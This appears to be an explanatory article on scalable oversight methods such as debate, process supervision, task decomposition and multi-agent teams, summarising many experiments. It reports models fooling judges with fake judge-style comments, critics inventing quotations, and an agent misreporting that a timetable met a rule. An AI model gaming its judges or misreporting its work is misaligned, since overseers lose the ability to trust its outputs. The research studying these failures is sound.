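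Stability limits how fast small errors add up. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. In the tunnel argument, a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false, so ρ is 100. Now suppose the conclusion is that most studies find a drug works, and 66 of 99 do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be flawed to overturn the majority. If 17 chosen at random were flawed, each of the 66 would have a 17/66, or about 26%, chance of being flawed, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 studies supported the drug, one flawed study could reverse the conclusion, and ρ would be 50.

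An unstable argument loses even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is the safe way to fail, since people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many rough judgments being exactly right. That is sensible for drug trials, but it means the method excludes many of the long chains of reasoning that made obfuscation a problem. An early version of the proof defined stability wrongly, which made the main theorem incorrect, and three of the researchers found and fixed the mistake.

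A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), drops the probabilities. The critic chooses which subclaim to open, as in the original debate, but can also object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. If the objection is right, the proposer loses. If the argument isn't too sensitive, the critic can pick subclaims at random, with carefully chosen odds, and have at least a 1/ρ chance of hitting a false one in each round. With 99 subclaims per claim, three rounds and ρ = 4, there are 970,299 leaves, but each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one, so about 300 debates would find one with 99% probability.

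Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for every question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can obtain people's verdicts but has no information about how they reach them. Solving the problem of unstable arguments would therefore take more knowledge of how people judge or a different kind of check, rather than better rules for debaters.

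So far, attempts to train language models on these rules have produced poor results. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters as prover and estimator on questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover mostly lost, and its subclaims drifted from the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory and the way models learn, rather than to scale. That is hard to accept because, by their own account, the models were small, the trees were shallow and the verdicts at the leaves were noisy. The drifting subclaims are still a useful warning, because the theory assumes that everyone can recognise a valid split.

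### Checking every step

In debate, the judge saves time by checking only a single leaf. A more direct approach is process supervision, which means checking every step of a system's reasoning instead of only the final answer, as in outcome supervision.

A model asked for 12 × 15 might write that 12 × 10 = 120 and 12 × 5 = 60, or that 12 × 10 = 130 and 12 × 5 = 50. Both solutions add up to 180, so outcome supervision rewards them equally. Process supervision rejects the second one and shows the model where it went wrong.

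In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues compared process and outcome supervision. Outcome supervision produced correct final answers with less labeling, but correct reasoning required feedback on the steps or something that approximated it. As a general rule, they recommended outcome supervision when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process supervision otherwise. Most open-ended objectives lack such a measure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits a 2023 paper by Lightman and colleagues with showing that process supervision can be highly effective for mathematical reasoning.

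Since then, the main obstacle has been the cost of labelling steps. Developers usually train a process reward model to predict which steps are good. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that such a model can be biased and open to reward hacking, while a trustworthy check of the final answer is hard to hack but gives little guidance. The textbook likewise warns that a model may learn to write steps that sound right. Some researchers reward both the steps and the final answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) tests mixtures in which the steps count for 90%, 50% or 10% of the reward.

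Much recent work gets step scores from final answers instead of people. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one method, in which a model finishes a partial solution many times and the latest step is scored by how often the result is correct. If 6 of 8 attempts succeed, the step gets 0.75. This score is only a rough guide, since a good model may recover from a bad step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to mark each step and then predict whether the final answer is right. Only the prediction earns a reward, but marking the steps accurately helps the model predict. A model with 4 billion parameters learned to do this well from 3,200 labelled solutions.

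All of these methods require a known right answer to each training problem, so they can't be used in the case where Uesato and colleagues thought process supervision was most needed. A developer who trains a system to plan public transport, for example, has no right answer from which to derive scores for the steps. Someone has to judge the steps on their merits, as the overseer does when she gives approval in MONA.

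### Experiments with critics

Most recent experiments on debate test a simpler setup than a tree. A model gives a whole answer, a critic attacks it, and a weaker judge decides whether it is right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used this setup to train one version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems. The smaller Flash Lite judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers.

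Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, it did so in about 90% of its solutions. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to act as a critic too, rewarding it for getting solutions rejected.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
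|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to cheat. In early runs it wrote ever longer criticisms and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply partly offset the damage. When they asked the solver for numbered steps without adding a critic, accuracy peaked lower and fell quickly.

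*Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) describes a similar experiment without such limits. A critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, sometimes after agreeing with the solution. A weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy kept improving. This result, which comes from a single random seed, suggests that training can improve the solver's answers even when the debates are bad and the judge's verdicts are unreliable.

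Critics don't help every judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models, without training them, on programming and logic puzzles. In three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that combines wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two it made no difference. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Elasky and colleagues' update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds a mathematics test and describes a minimum level of ability that the judge needs.

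Longer debates may matter more in training than in use. Elasky and colleagues found that a single criticism gave almost all the benefit. But Gould and colleagues imitated training by choosing the best of many attempts, and found that extra rounds made judges harder to fool (*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, 2026). Improving the critic as well as the proposer added little.

Human judges are the better test of whether people can supervise AI this way. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. In the main experiment, people chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements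 instead, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance.

This is a real improvement for people, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two statements. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people judged the same debate and their votes were weighted.

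The models in these studies are now behind the frontier, and better critics may help more. But except for Guan and Hou's attempt, these experiments don't test whether a debate can work down through a large tree of claims to one that settles it. They show that criticizing a whole answer often helps on questions where the experimenters already know the right answer. Kenton and colleagues expect value judgments to be harder, because it is more difficult to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one when no objective answer exists.

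### A proof, a budget, a research direction and a novel

Whether debate could work for an open-ended objective depends on what the leaves look like and on how the conclusion depends on them.

Each leaf of a mathematical proof has a clear answer, because a step either follows from earlier ones or doesn't. But a proof is as unstable as an argument can be. One bad step can ruin it, so checking a few steps at random is nearly useless. A computer can check every step if someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest doing this for mathematical claims and keeping debate for the rest.

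A budget's leaves can also be checked separately. The judge can compare the price of a tunnelling machine with a supplier's quote without understanding the rest of the metro. Stability depends on the gap between the estimate and the spending limit. If the council can spend 5 billion and the estimate is 4 billion, many items could be slightly wrong and the line would still be affordable. If the estimate is 4.99 billion, nearly any error could change that conclusion.

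The more serious danger is a missing item, such as the cost of moving gas pipes. A critic in a debate earns a reward for pointing out the omission, which is an advantage over amplification. The critic could also point out that the cheaper line misses the poor district's hospital. But the critic wins with this objection only if the judge knows that the council cares about the hospital. Otherwise, she may treat it as irrelevant.

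Choosing a research direction is harder. Some leaves are checkable, such as whether anyone has tried an experiment before or whether a laboratory could afford it. But Li and colleagues describe a social science project in which a system might calculate hundreds of statistics about different groups and report only the most surprising one. Every number in the report could be correct, so checking them individually would not reveal the selective reporting. Barnes and Christiano encountered the same trick in their physics debates and responded by letting the honest side dispute whether the claims, taken together, support the conclusion. That helps, but the dispute then covers more than a small piece of the work.

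The main question about a research direction is usually whether the results would matter, and good researchers often answer it from experience they can't spell out. The discussion of *Debate update* acknowledges that debate probably isn't good at supervising knowledge of this kind, which comes from seeing patterns in many cases rather than from reasoning step by step. A judge could still use a debate to rule out directions that are impossible, unaffordable or already explored, but she would have much less help choosing among the rest.

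For a novel, the claims a judge can easily check are mostly unimportant. A critic can show that a character's eyes change from brown to blue between two chapters, and the judge can confirm it by reading two sentences. If the critic says that the ending is unearned, the judge has to read the whole book. She can do that in a few days, so size isn't the obstacle it is with a long proof or a metro budget. But she may still disagree with another reader about the ending, and they can't settle who is right by breaking the claim into smaller ones about the plot or the prose.

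## What happened when people and language models worked in pieces

In late 2018, Ought tested whether people could solve hard problems when no one had time to do the whole job. In its relay experiment, 103 programmers took turns on 40 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. A simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then passed both to someone who had seen none of the earlier work.

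The problems were bounded tasks, since each had a single correct answer that the website could check. Nobody split them in advance. Players could read the original problem, and each decided what to do next and what to leave for others. They solved four problems in about 48 hours of work.

This poor result is only weak evidence against working in pieces. The players spent 48 hours on 40 problems, or an average of 72 minutes each, and one of them working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Many chains stopped before they had used as much time as one person might have taken. Ought also concluded little because most players were new to the format and needed several turns to learn that leaving the work in good order for the next person mattered more than racing for the answer. Some couldn't have solved the problems alone, so a failure might have had nothing to do with the splitting. Ought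 didn't run a careful comparison with people working alone, either.

The individual chains are more informative than the total. The longest had 41 players, who made a lot of progress but never noticed that one line of code recorded a number's first digit wrongly. Ten minutes was hardly enough to understand the program, let alone check every line that strangers had written. Another chain's answer was off by only 0.00000001, but the problem still counted as unsolved.

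One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job that took no knowledge of the wider problem, such as writing a fast test of whether a number is prime. Ought also found it useful for players to simplify the notes during part of their turn, write tests for finished parts, and mark which jobs were ready to start. All of this is work on dividing up the problem, and players have to fit it into the same ten minutes.

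In a related series of seven one-hour sessions, people answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Each participant saw only one subquestion from a tree, usually for 90 seconds, and could split it further. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way. Based on this evidence, Ought called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also came to think that limiting the amount of text passed between workers would be a better test than a tight time limit.

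Taking at least six times as long would be a serious drawback for a company that pays people by the hour, but it matters less if the workers are fast copies of an AI model. Cheap copies would not have solved the 41-player chain's problem, though, because each new player started with as little context as the one before.

### Summaries of summaries

Three years later, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, gave most of the pieces to a language model. They wanted OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize whole novels, which averaged more than 100,000 words, although it could read only about 1,500 words at a time. A fixed program did the splitting:

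1. It cut the book into short sections.
2. The model summarized each section.
3. The program joined several summaries together, and the model summarized those.
4. This repeated until one summary of the whole book remained.

Each level shortened the text by a factor of about 5 to 10. The model always had the context that it was summarizing part of a book. Its input could include summaries of earlier sections, but nothing from later ones. The task is somewhere between bounded and open-ended, because a summary has a definite input and length, but its quality is a matter of judgment.

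With this method, people judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, so they didn't have to read the book. Having them judge or write whole-book summaries directly would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. Training treated each summary as a separate episode and passed no reward between episodes, as in short-sighted training.

Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and just over 15% received a 5. Human-written summaries sometimes received these scores too, but they scored much higher on average. Summaries of whole books scored clearly lower than summaries at any single level.

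Wu and colleagues give an example of an error caused by missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the wider chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model was given only the passage and described it as a marriage proposal. At the next level, the model was given only that description, so it could not catch the mistake.

Other losses involve no mistake at any level. A mystery novel may mention a key in chapter 2 that matters in chapter 30, and a good summary of chapter 2 might leave it out. Signs of love or resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary, even when together they are a main theme. If every level has a 50% chance of keeping a detail, one detail in eight will survive three levels on average.

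Summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* show the effect of working in pieces on a whole book. The best human summary covers his childhood, marriage and rise in politics, while the model's best summary starts with him winning the presidency. A version of the model trained only to imitate human summaries kept a mention of a woman named Laura who had breast cancer, without explaining who she was.

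Current models can read a whole novel at once, so novels no longer need to be split. The difficulty remains for anything too large for one worker to take in, such as the records of a ten-year metro project. Wu and colleagues suggested that a model could learn where to split a text instead of following a fixed program, but they doubted this would help when the important information is spread thinly across the whole book.

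### How errors add up

A long chain can also fail because of ordinary mistakes. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 100 steps are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

EleutherAI, an open research group, gave GPT-3 arithmetic problems with nested brackets, such as (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1. The researchers decided how to split the problems and showed the model examples worked out step by step from the innermost bracket. The model could see the whole expression throughout. It solved 66% of the simplest problems when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly. With two more levels of nesting, the figures were 17% and 2%. Splitting helped at every level, but one wrong step often made the final answer wrong, and longer problems had more steps to get wrong.

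The benefit disappeared on mathematical word problems, which have no fixed procedure for choosing the calculations. GPT-3 got 22% right with worked steps and 21% without, and guessing would have scored 20%. Current models are far better than GPT-3 and solve such problems easily, but the contrast still matters because GPT-3 was given a method for the arithmetic and had to find one for the word problems.

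One way to repair a chain is to do each step several times and take a vote. Suppose three workers attempt every step independently, each with a 99% chance of being right. The majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997

Over 100 steps, the chance of no error rises from 37% to 0.9997¹⁰⁰, or about 97%.

Voting works only if the workers' mistakes are mostly independent. It strengthens whatever answer the model gives most often, even if that answer is wrong. If a model misunderstands one step and gets it wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three copies will be wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 copies about 98% of the time.

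Voting also requires answers that can be compared, such as the number that any two workers get when they multiply correctly. Two good architects will almost never draw the same bus shelter, so someone would have to decide which designs count as the same answer, or which is better. The check would then depend on that person's judgment instead of the vote.

### A million moves without a mistake

The largest demonstration of splitting and voting uses the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, sits on the first of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 moves and 20 disks need 1,048,575.

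In earlier tests, leading reasoning models of 2025 usually solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with up to five or six disks, but failed completely as the number grew. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved it with 20 disks in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

They split the task as finely as possible, with one move per worker. Each worker was a fresh copy of the model that saw the rules, the overall goal, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It answered with one move and the resulting position, and the next worker started from there.

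At every step, several copies answered independently until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If a copy is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, then the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Most copies in the experiment had an error rate of roughly 1 in 1,000. At that rate, with a lead of three, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, so a million-step run has about a 99.9% chance of being perfect. At an error rate of 1 in 100, that chance falls to about 34%, but requiring a lead of four raises it to about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which keeps the amount of computation manageable.

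Voting would not have worked on long subtasks. If each worker made 1,000 moves with a 1% chance of error on each, only about one attempt in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and the attempts would rarely agree. Splitting the work into single moves made the votes easy to compare.

Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, and asked another copy. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, apparently because the model had become confused and was repeating itself. Throwing these answers away reduced the number of steps at which the first two copies were both wrong.

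The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Most steps finished quickly, but one took 18 rounds of voting before the right answer won. Some copies at that step read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and treated disk 14 as the top disk instead of disk 2. They chose the same illegal move but recorded the resulting position in different ways, so their votes counted as two separate answers. The step had an unusually high error rate for no obvious reason, even though the puzzle's million steps are nearly identical.

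The workers could succeed because the researchers gave every one of them a complete method:

- If the previous move didn't move the smallest disk, move it one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

With two disks, the smallest disk goes to the middle peg, the large disk goes to the third peg, and the smallest disk joins it. The same two rules solve the puzzle with 20 disks. No worker has to plan, because each needs to know only the rules, the previous move and the current position of the disks. A summary of a chapter, however, may leave out something the next worker needs, and so could the notes that relay players left for each other.

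The researchers also had the advantage of knowing the right move at every step, so they could measure each model's error rate on a sample and calculate the necessary lead before starting. For an open-ended objective, nobody has a set of correct answers to measure errors against.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program can also solve the puzzle. They tested whether a model could carry out a known plan over a very long time, which they call execution, and left finding the plan, which they call insight, for later work. The 2018 tests of amplification also didn't test whether a model could find the plan, because a hand-written program did the splitting.

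A smaller experiment was a first step towards letting models design the split. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems, other copies voted on the proposals, and the process repeated. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. But multiplication is a bounded task, and schools already teach a good way to split it.

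Meyerson and colleagues argue that splitting work this finely could make AI safer, because each worker sees only a narrow part of the task, which people can audit and restrict, and small models can do most of the work. This is plausible for steps with a known right answer, but the puzzle didn't test the safety claim because no worker had anything to gain by cheating.

### Teams against single agents

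Most practical tasks don't come with a complete method, so a team of agents has to communicate. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team on six sets of bounded tasks. In some teams, a coordinating model divided the task and combined the results. In others, agents discussed the problem as equals. Some teams used both a coordinator and discussion, while in others agents worked separately and their answers were joined without being compared. Every agent started with a description of the whole task, and each team shared a total text budget equal to a single agent's.

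The table gives average success rates for the single agent and for the best and worst kinds of team.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing companies' finances | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Routine office work | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Working at a computer's command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |
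| Planning how to make objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Kim and colleagues' headline figures, a gain of 80.8% and a loss of 70.0%, are relative to the single agent's performance. In percentage points, teams gained up to 28 in finance and lost up to 40 in planning. Averaged over all tasks and teams, splitting the work made almost no difference.

The finance tasks divided naturally. One agent looked at news and regulation, another read company filings, a third examined operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to do these jobs one after another and explored each less thoroughly.

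Splitting up the planning tasks worked badly. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the list of available materials and a third to making the wall. Neither of the first two jobs needed its own agent, since looking up a recipe takes an instant and every agent could already see the materials. The team used up its budget discussing three steps that one agent could have taken alone.

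Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help when work has parallel parts and do harm when each step depends on the last. But every move in the Towers of Hanoi depends on the one before, and splitting that puzzle into a million pieces worked very well, so the number of dependent steps can't be the whole explanation. Each worker on the puzzle received a complete, compact record of its current state and a rule for using that record. The Minecraft teams had to share what they knew through messages, and they had little to gain from doing so because of how the coordinator had split the work.

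The fixed budget also puts teams at a disadvantage. A coordinated team took about 28 turns where a single agent took about 7, so each agent had less room to think. Equal budgets fairly test which arrangement uses computing power best, but not whether a team with a larger budget would still do worse. That second question matters more to someone who wants to split a task for safety and is willing to use more computing power.

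Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents rarely helps once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule predicted most results on the software and command-line tasks. The office tasks were an exception, because one kind of team did slightly better than a single agent that already solved 63% of them. When Kim and colleagues accounted for similarity between results from the same set of tasks, the pattern behind the rule was no longer statistically significant.

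The study also estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause. It reports this as an amplification of errors, 17.2 times for agents working separately and 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. The failure rate itself rose much less. Averaged over all six sets of tasks, separate agents succeeded 37% of the time, a single agent 47%, and teams with a coordinator 46%. A coordinator did reduce one kind of mistake that matters for long projects. Single agents overlooked something established earlier in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with about 8% for coordinated teams.

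Coordination also limits how large a team can usefully grow. In the same study, the number of turns rose faster than the number of agents, and Kim and colleagues estimate that a team of ten would need about 157 turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, though total use kept rising with every agent added. These token counts don't measure how good the applications were.

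The models in Kim and colleagues' study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the most capable. Stronger single agents leave less room for a team to improve results on tasks of this size, but they also make harder tasks possible, and a team might help again on those.

### What splitting adds on longer tasks

Comparing separate systems can't easily show which feature made the difference, so Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, removed parts of one system and measured the effect. Their system operates Android phones. A planning model splits the user's request into ordered subgoals, and a second model chooses actions based on the current subgoal and what is on the screen. Others track progress and carry out the actions. At the end, a separate check compares the result with the full request.

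They tested it on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in apps such as calendars, contacts and expense trackers. The tasks are bounded, and a program checks whether the phone ends up in the right state. The full system succeeded 79.4% of the time on 90 of these tasks. When one agent did all the jobs, with nearly every other feature still in place, the success rate fell to 53.3%. The difference of 26.1 points has a 95% confidence interval of 16.7 to 35.6, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

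The benefit didn't carry over to short tasks, where a planner has little to keep track of. On a second benchmark, which tested simple actions on a single web page, the split system succeeded 70.2% of the time and the single agent 78.2%. That difference could be due to chance, but splitting raised the cost per task from $0.38 to $0.63.

Removing the split took away the list of subgoals and also put planning, deciding and acting into one model's memory. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes, so the 26-point difference may come partly from giving each model less to read.

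Favreau and colleagues also tried weaker models in different roles. Using them in every role except choosing actions made no measurable difference, even though those roles included planning. Using a weaker model to choose actions as well cut success from 79.4% to 10.0%. Splitting the task had left nearly all of the difficulty in that one role. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that in teams with a coordinator, strong workers mattered more than a strong coordinator on the web-search task.

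This is encouraging for anyone who worries that splitting is the hard part, but only for tasks like these. The subgoals are obvious when the request is to add three appointments to a calendar. When the task is to plan a public health programme, the planner has to discover them, and a weak model might fail to.

The ablation was also run on an early version of the system. Favreau and colleagues later raised the system's success rate on AndroidWorld to 98.0% but did not repeat the comparison. Perfect scores have since been reported for several other systems on the same tasks, so AndroidWorld is no longer much use for testing the limits of either approach.

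### Training the splitter

The phone system used existing models without further training. In *JHiMA-WebRL*, Mondal and Wang (2026) trained one model to split tasks and another to carry them out, on websites for shopping, discussion, software and maps. The first model wrote a list of subtasks from the request and the opening page, and the second received both the original request and the list. These tasks were also bounded, with success judged by a set of rules or a language model.

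During training, the splitter wrote several plans for each task, and the worker attempted each plan several times. A plan that succeeded in three of four attempts scored higher than one that succeeded only once. The splitter could therefore learn which instructions this worker could follow. Together the two models had 14 billion parameters and succeeded on 37.2% of tasks. A single agent with 32 billion parameters, trained on the same tasks, succeeded on 24.0%.

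Some of the gain may come from the splitter's earlier training on about 76,000 plans written by a much stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex. But Mondal and Wang found that training both models together worked better than training only the worker, so the splitter also learned something from the results.

Splitting the task made these agents more capable but did not shorten their horizon. In the book experiment each summary received its own reward, but here a single reward at the end of the task trained both the plan and every action in it. This matters for safety because training could reinforce a multi-step hack, just as ordinary long-horizon training can.

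### Everyday requests

*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these comparisons to open-ended work. It used 104 requests of the kind people make at work, in their studies and at home. An agent might have to research a subject on the web and then turn the findings into a report or slides. By the time it starts editing, it can easily fail to follow an early instruction about format.

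In Zheng and colleagues' system, a model divides the request into up to six subtasks. Later subtasks receive the answers and files from earlier ones, but not the full record of how they were produced. The system keeps the original request throughout. At the end, a verifier compares the finished work with that request and triggers repairs if something is missing. The researchers tested the splitting and the final check separately, using the model GLM-5.2.

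| | Average score (0 to 1) | Minutes per task | Tasks scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 | 9 |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 38.1 | 3 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 | 2 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 | 5 |

Splitting and checking brought the same improvement, but checking added about two minutes per task and splitting about ten. Using both improved results by less than the sum of their separate improvements, probably because they often fix the same failures. A shorter subtask makes the agent less likely to forget an instruction, and checking against the original request catches the omission if the agent forgets anyway. With only 104 tasks, differences of a few hundredths could also be partly chance. The version with neither feature beat the full system on 12 tasks.

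One example shows why a system that splits a request needs to keep the original wording. A user asked an agent to revise slides about the language of flowers using Wikipedia, add a picture, delete a slide and rewrite the conclusion. The system split this into a research subtask and an editing subtask. The research went well, but the editing stopped with a technical error and produced no file. Checking only the research would not have revealed the failure. The verifier detected that the slides were missing, and the repair stage made them from the material already collected.

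The final check isn't reliable enough to replace a person. It sent nine of the 104 results back for repair, and three of those still failed afterwards. The full system's average score was well below 1, so the check also passed some work on the first attempt that later lost marks.

These requests are open-ended in their wording, and in most cases the model had to work out how to divide them itself. But the benchmark came with 767 scoring points for its 104 tasks, and another language model graded the results against them. Unlike the user who wanted new slides, a council that wants better public transport couldn't say at the start what the result should include.

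## Whether good parts make a good whole

A missing file is easy to notice, which is how a final check caught the agent that finished its research on flowers but produced no slides. A failure is much harder to catch when every subtask succeeds. People who rely on decomposition often reason that if each subtask was done as asked, the whole must serve the goal. Suppose S₁ to Sₙ stand for what the splitter asked of each of n workers, and G for the goal. Successful workers make S₁ to Sₙ true. The conclusion also needs a further premise:

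if S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ, then G.

If two workers each correctly count the primes in one half of a range, adding their counts gives the correct total. For most goals, whoever splits the work has to judge whether good parts will make a good whole, and the workers' success at their parts is no evidence that this judgment was right.

### Cancelling the wrong software

*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes an office task in which good parts may not make a good whole. An agent must review a company's software subscriptions and recommend which contracts to renew, renegotiate or cancel. It divides the task into eight steps, such as finding the contracts, collecting usage data and putting the prices on the same basis.

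| Subtask, done as asked | What happens to the company | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Convert every contract to a monthly cost | The comparison hides an annual contract that renews automatically next week | Lost constraint |
| Compare how much people use each tool | A tool used mostly by automated accounts looks idle, because only human logins reach the comparison | Lost context |
| Cancel a cheap, rarely used tool to meet the budget | A tool the company is keeping stops working properly, because it relied on the cancelled one | Unseen interaction |

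The lost constraint is the easiest to fix. Whoever assigns the price comparison can also ask for renewal dates, if they remember that the deadline matters. The lost context is harder to fix. The agent saw that most of the activity came from automated accounts but didn't pass that on, and a better instruction would have helped only if its writer already knew about those accounts. The interaction doesn't show up in either tool's price or usage, so studying each tool separately with more care wouldn't reveal it.

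Ritchie and colleagues add a case in which the source data is incomplete. The agent accurately lists the spending in the finance department's workbook, but the workbook omits subscriptions that some staff have paid for on individual cards. Checking the list against the workbook will not reveal them.

These four cases are illustrations rather than measurements, and they involve one agent moving between levels of its own plan. That agent could at least look back at what it had read, which separate workers who see only their own piece couldn't do.

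Ritchie and colleagues found similar failures in real runs. In one, every course in a student's timetable had to be at second-year level. The model correctly ruled out a first-year statistics course, then added it later while fixing an overloaded semester, and reported that all the courses met the rule. In another, it saved 44 books from a library spreadsheet to a new file and checked that file, but never checked whether it had read the whole catalogue. The researchers picked their examples from tasks that the original model failed and a further-trained version passed, so the examples don't show how common such failures are.

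The further training used 363 office tasks and raised the success rate on 40 similar tasks from 10.0% to 27.5%. It also helped with software, which the training tasks didn't include. This result comes from one model and one training run, but it suggests that models can learn to keep track of the larger goal while working on a subtask. However, the training scored each run by how many of the task's final requirements it met, and applied that score to the whole run. Short-sighted training lacks this signal, so an overseer would have to notice, when the agent converts the prices, that a renewal date is about to disappear from the comparison.

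### Yudkowsky's challenge to amplification

Anyone who read the whole subscription file could find these mistakes. Yudkowsky was more worried about systems that no one inside them could understand. MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* contains his 2018 objections and Christiano's replies.

Yudkowsky began with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese characters, and the room gives sensible answers in Chinese. Searle used this to argue that following such rules isn't understanding. Yudkowsky instead concluded that the room as a whole can understand Chinese even if the person doesn't, and that the person then has no influence over what the room says. For example, the person's taste in food wouldn't affect what the room orders for dinner.

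He thought the same could happen to good intentions in an amplification tree, where each person works for a day and nobody understands the overall task. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Kind people can't refuse to help with something cruel if they can't tell what they are helping with.

Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that relies on calculus and has no simple everyday analogy. If each worker started the day knowing arithmetic and could learn algebra by the evening, he couldn't see how any number of them could invent the method, unless they were carrying out the steps of a larger program they didn't understand. In that case, the reasoning would happen in the program, and the workers' good character wouldn't control it.

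Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system is aligned because its parts are. In his view, misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization. His plan was to start with weak agents that don't do the dangerous kind, combine them in a way that adds ability but not dangerous optimization, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could jointly carry out a harmful search. For example, a tree of agents might generate many answers and keep the ones its members approved of most. Yudkowsky expected this to produce answers that manipulate them. Christiano thought the real disagreement was about how far thinking can be broken into parts, and he wanted to settle it by experiment.

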